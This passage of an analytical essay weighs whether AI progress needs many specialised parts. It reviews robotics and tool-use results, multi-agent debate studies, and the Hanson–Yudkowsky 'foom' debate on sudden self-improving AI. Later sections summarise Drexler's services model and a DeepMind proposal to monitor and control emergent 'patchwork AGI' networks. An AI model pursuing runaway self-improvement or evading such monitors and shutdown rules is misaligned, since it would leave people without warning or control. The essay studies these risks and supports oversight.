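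General models can also make the specialists more useful. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), an internal general model sped up more than 30 biology models about fourfold on average, in just under four weeks. A specialist that costs a quarter as much to run is worth keeping longer, even if a general model could eventually do its job.

### Robots

Until recently, most engineers expected robots to need specialized models trained on recordings of robot movements. In late 2026, language models not built for robots began to compete with these specialized models.

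Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted it in ten new rooms. Over ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack.

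Progress on real robots has been quick too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which a two-armed robot tries 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Neither result shows how a purpose-built model would have done. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several tests into one index and now ranks language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports more mixed results from a simulated contest. Four language models followed instructions and understood space far better than the dedicated models, but all four lost to a dedicated model called Paimon at complex handling, such as opening doors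 and pouring.

A robot that needs both kinds of skill could therefore use a language model to decide what to do and a dedicated model to move the hands, but how the two are joined matters. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested several arrangements on one two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test. When it steered the robot directly from what the camera saw, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, where a conventional set of control programs succeeded 30% of the time. These are small experiments by a company that sells AI services, but they illustrate a general risk with modules. The robot can't make a movement that isn't on the list, however well the model interprets the scene.

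The contest that 新智元 describes also included experiments with parts removed. Without feedback on how its movements had differed from its plan, one system's success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and it needed about twice as many decisions. The system put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeatedly tried the same failed placement. Minsky's memory of failure was supposed to prevent this behaviour, and here a plain list of past actions was enough to prevent it.

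### What tools add

Testing the same model with and without tools gives a cleaner comparison. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. In 2025, three developers published scores on it for a model alone and for the same model with web search and a program for running code.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | 20.3% | 24.9% | 4.6 points |
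| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 points |

The gain depends on the model as well as the tools. xAI had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning to use tools, which may explain why it gained almost three times as much as o3.

Gemini 3 Pro without tools nearly matched Grok 4 with a search engine and a code interpreter, so one advance in general models raised scores about as much as the two tools together, as the bitter lesson predicts. But Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher with tools, so the better model had not made them redundant. Scores have risen a great deal since, and the comparison would have to be repeated for each new model.

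Some of the gain has little to do with methods, because search gives a model facts it never learned and can also lead it to the test's answers. In 2025, researchers at Scale AI found that on about 3% of the questions in several well-known tests, including this one, models with search came across copies of the test with the answers.

The code interpreter is better evidence for Marcus. A network that multiplies two fifty-digit numbers in writing has to get thousands of small steps right, while a computer does it exactly in less than a millisecond. More training is unlikely to ever make the network the more efficient way to multiply. The argument for a separate part is strongest for jobs like this one, where an exact procedure exists and the model can easily detect that it applies. There is no such procedure for guessing why a guest left a party early, and nobody has written a program that would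 help a language model do it.

### Groups of AI agents

Another way to add parts is to use several AI agents at once. The simplest arrangement is a vote. If three AI agents each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If three models are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time, and two-thirds of the computation is wasted. Copies of one model share some mistakes but not all. Their answers vary because each copy makes random choices as it writes, but they have the same weights and so the same gaps in knowledge.

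In many systems the AI agents also debate, reading and criticising one another's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting alone accounted for most of the benefit credited to debate. They also proved that in a simple model of debate, the agents' average belief in the right answer is not expected to rise from one round to the next. Agents can be persuaded out of a right answer as easily as into one, so a debate needs something that favours the truth, such as a proof that anyone can check.

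Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debating systems on nine benchmarks. The systems often did no better than one model that answered several times and took the most common answer, even when debating used more computation. Debates improved when the participants were different models, as Minsky would have expected. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, had a model combine either answers from different models or repeated answers from the single best one. Using only the best model usually gave better results, because the others lowered the average quality. Mixing helped when the models were about equally good and had different strengths.

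Larger claims for groups of models often ignore how much computation they use. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead model with several assistants did 90% better than a single model on the company's internal research test. It also reported that such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that on a related test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained most of the differences in performance.

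Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT made a fairer comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) by giving groups of AI agents the same token budget as single agents. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. On financial analysis, where revenue and costs can be studied separately, a group with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

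Some of this loss occurs because every agent has to read the same background. Suppose the total budget is 100,000 tokens and each AI agent must first read 20,000 tokens of background. A single agent has 80,000 left to think with. Four agents have 20,000 left in total, or 5,000 each, and any messages they send each other reduce that further. Splitting the work helps only if each agent can manage with a small part of the background.

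The benefit of adding agents also shrank as the single AI agent got better. Once it succeeded about 45% of the time, adding more agents tended to help little or make results worse. A group of agents that outperforms this year's model working alone may therefore not outperform the next one.

This evidence doesn't show whether a group can keep producing new ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three models talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. The models kept using new words, but the meaning of their conversations soon stopped changing. The researchers used an embedding model to measure how far the text's meaning had shifted from the opening rounds, with 0 meaning no change. The average over the last 500 rounds was only 0.19. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

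Kong and colleagues tried thirteen remedies, including larger groups, different instructions and a memory designed to avoid repetition, but none reliably restored variety. Raising the randomness of one model's word choices to the maximum gave it 36 times the vocabulary, but the range of its meanings fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Combining models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, which counts against the idea that a mixed group will be diverse. One model talking to itself levelled off in a similar way, so the cause may be feeding a model's output back to it, regardless of which other models take part.

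The experiment suggests that swapping one language model for another adds less variety than it seems to. Models from different makers still learned from much of the same text and produce their answers in the same way. The experiment doesn't show that groups fail at solving problems, because people might also run out of things to say without a topic, a task or news from outside, and the Reddit users had all three. Minsky's agencies were supposed to differ in how they represent a problem, as Wu's algebra differs from AlphaGeometry's diagrams, and adding a fourth language model to the conversation doesn't provide that kind of difference.

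## How does the answer affect how suddenly AI could advance?

Minsky's question matters for AI risk because the answer affects how much warning people would get. If intelligence needs many separate tools, developers will presumably build them one at a time and in many places. People could then discover most of the dangers while the machines are still limited. If a few insights are enough, one project might find the last of them and pull far ahead before anyone else could copy its machine or check that it was safe.

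### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008. Their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their name for a scenario Yudkowsky thought likely, in which an AI improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself again, and within weeks or even hours becomes far more capable than anything else in the world.

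Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Hanson thought this was the closest anyone had come to deliberately creating a "foom", or runaway self-improvement. But progress did not run away. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

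Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output helps it make the next improvement. In his view, this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after their predictions, he estimated that about ten insights separated AI at the time from human level, and perhaps only one or two important ones. He also thought that an ordinary desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human.

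His main evidence was that humans do far more than chimpanzees, which he attributed mostly to a better brain design. Hanson saw that better design as a one-time gain that let people start accumulating culture. He argued that if someone gave a few people better brains and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has more accumulated knowledge.

They also disagreed about Cyc, Lenat's huge collection of hand-written facts. Hanson thought it was promising because he agreed with Lenat that AI programs learned slowly mainly for lack of knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would have almost nothing left except a little arithmetic and logic.

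Hanson's position sounds like Minsky's, but Hanson based his on the economics of innovation. The book's bibliography has no entry for Minsky. Yudkowsky did mention Minsky in a separate blog post from the same period, repeating the story that *Perceptrons* had stopped research on neural networks. A commenter using Minsky's name complained that Yudkowsky seemed not to have read *Perceptrons*, and Yudkowsky answered that he was no fan of neural networks.

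Yudkowsky wanted people to start working on AI safety at once, because if foom can happen at any time, the only chance to make AI safe is beforehand. But Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, that it was too early to put much effort into the problem. He compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

Hanson's reasoning depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it could arrive in a single jump in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%, which is high enough to justify preparing. If it needs a long series of small steps and researchers are at most halfway through them, that chance is close to zero. In the 2019 interview, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That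 estimate looks badly wrong seven years later, now that general models have solved open problems in mathematics and completed many freelance projects to a professional standard.

### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and they learned partly from human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned only by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level in three days.

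Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view that AI could advance suddenly. People had developed Go tactics for centuries, and the program did better without any of them. Hanson had expected AI companies to depend on parts from many other companies, yet one laboratory had pulled well ahead with a system simpler than its predecessor. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed world and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. But he thought even a narrow program should not have improved so fast if progress had to be slow and specialised.

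Hanson replied that programmers had always had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected a machine with abilities as broad as the world economy to do the same. So he thought AlphaGo Zero was very little evidence about whether simple tools would be enough. In the 2019 interview, he called AlphaGo a real lump, but no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

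Hanson was right that we can infer little about other tasks from success at one game. But someone could go on treating each success as just one more tool indefinitely, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence against that view. A reader who leaned towards Hanson named two findings that would change their mind. One was a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, which neuroscientists still don't have. The other was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. Language models have since come close to providing that record, at least in their basic design.

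### General ability from many limited systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered a third view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected very advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together, he argued, they could do anything a single superintelligent machine could, including developing new services.

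Drexler's theory divides intelligence among many parts, but it still allows for rapid progress. He thought the most direct route to an intelligence explosion was to automate AI research, with many systems doing different parts of the work and none rewriting its own code. He recommended giving AI services limited tasks and resources, leaving the choice of goals to people, and having independent systems check one another under conditions that make collusion hard.

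In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a scenario they call "patchwork AGI", in which such a network forms without anyone planning it. For example, one AI agent might receive a request for a financial report and ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them. None of the four could produce the report alone. If a large network could do this for most kinds of work, it would have general intelligence even though none of its members did.

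Tomašev and colleagues expect this mainly because the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will keep using cheaper specialized ones. The change could be gradual, as the network acquires more skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better program for dividing up the work. It could also go unnoticed, because developers usually test one model at a time. They therefore want monitors to look for tasks that a group of agents can do but no single member can, and for tightly connected clusters that might act as the core of a larger intelligence.

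They recommend four layers of protection:

- **Market rules.** AI agents would trade in a controlled environment with limited access to the outside world. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond and lose it if it acted negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity rose abnormally fast.
- **Standards for each agent.** Every agent would have to resist attacks and let authorised people shut it down.
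- **Oversight.** Trained people would watch for new kinds of failure and have the power to intervene.
- **Regulation.** The law would settle who is liable for harm, and would stop any group of agents from accumulating too much computing power.

Like Minsky's back-up methods, the layers protect one another only if they tend to fail for different reasons. The researchers also note that safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for a safety certificate.

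Part of their case has weakened because single models have improved a great deal since they wrote, when most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Working in a group also tends to add less to what the members can do alone as those members get better. But a network could still be cheaper, and a network of very capable agents would need most of the same safeguards.

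### How the predictions turned out

The table, updated from *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compares some positions in the 2008–2011 debate with what has happened since.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | No; language models learned far more from text |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly less likely than not | Yes |
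| Will one project's improvements help its rivals? | Not much | Yes, as designs converge | Yes |
| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and accumulated content | All three, with vast amounts of computing power and text |

The review concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall, but one commenter thought Yudkowsky did better on very general designs and early arrival, and Hanson on huge investments and large projects that sell their products to the world.

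Yudkowsky has since said that language models such as GPT-3 were simpler and more general than even he had argued they would be, and that Hanson did not expect such systems to exist. Events favour Yudkowsky over Hanson here. One basic network design, the transformer, now handles text, speech and images, and companies train it for very different tasks in much the same way. But the review found no clear prediction in the book that simple designs would generalise so widely. Yudkowsky had predicted that a human-level AI could learn many jobs, which is compatible with a very complicated design.

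Hanson predicted more accurately than Yudkowsky how progress would spread. In 2008 every AI project seemed to have its own design, and Yudkowsky expected this to keep each improvement within the project that made it. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge, as cars did. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and nearly every major AI company adopted it. Between April and November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google published successively higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and a year later models from Anthropic and OpenAI led Epoch AI's capabilities index.

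The spread of written reasoning is an even better example. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, about four months later. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two kinds of test-time scaling* that adopting such methods, which spend more computing power on each answer, has probably sped up AI progress in general. A single idea seems to have sped up the whole field, but OpenAI did not have it to itself for long.

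This evidence is limited because public tests mostly compare released models, and companies have stronger ones that they use internally. Yudkowsky's scenario also begins when an AI can do most of the work of improving itself, so companies could have similarly capable models for years before one suddenly pulled ahead.

### Many mechanisms, one leader

The simplicity of a design does not by itself determine whether one project or many will lead, though both sides of the debate tended to assume that a simple design would favour one and a complicated design would favour many. The transformer is simple, but everyone could copy it. The human brain, on Minsky's account, has hundreds of different mechanisms, yet it put one species far ahead because other animals could not copy it. One company could also own all the services in Drexler's picture of AI.

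Hanson's own list of what lets one competitor get far ahead treats these as separate matters. One item is how much quality depends on a few crucial choices. Others are how easily information leaks to rivals and whether competitors share standards. A small calculation shows how they fit together. Suppose the leading company makes $r$ improvements a year, each worth $g$ points on some test, and its rivals copy each one after $\tau$ years. Its average lead is then

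$$L = r\,g\,\tau$$

If a company makes two improvements a year worth 10 points each, and rivals copy each one after six months, its lead averages 10 points. The average is the same with two hundred improvements a year worth 0.1 points each. If copying takes two years, the lead averages 40 points in both cases. The size of the improvements mostly affects how much the lead varies. When copying takes six months and the two large improvements come at random times, the company has no lead 37% of the time and a lead of 30 points or more 8% of the time. With two hundred small ones, the lead stays between about 8 and 12 points nearly all the time.

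The number of improvements needed to build a machine can also differ from the number of mechanisms in it. A network with one learning procedure may need thousands of small discoveries about data, chips and training before it works well, and that procedure may then produce many mechanisms inside the network. Someone could therefore agree or disagree with Minsky about minds and still expect either one company to win or a close race.

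Yudkowsky's concern about self-improvement enters the formula through $r$. If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast and copying still takes six months, an average lead of 10 points grows to 100. If AI also makes copying ten times as fast, the lead stays at 10, although everyone advances much more quickly. A company that keeps its best model for its own research speeds up that research without helping its rivals copy it faster.
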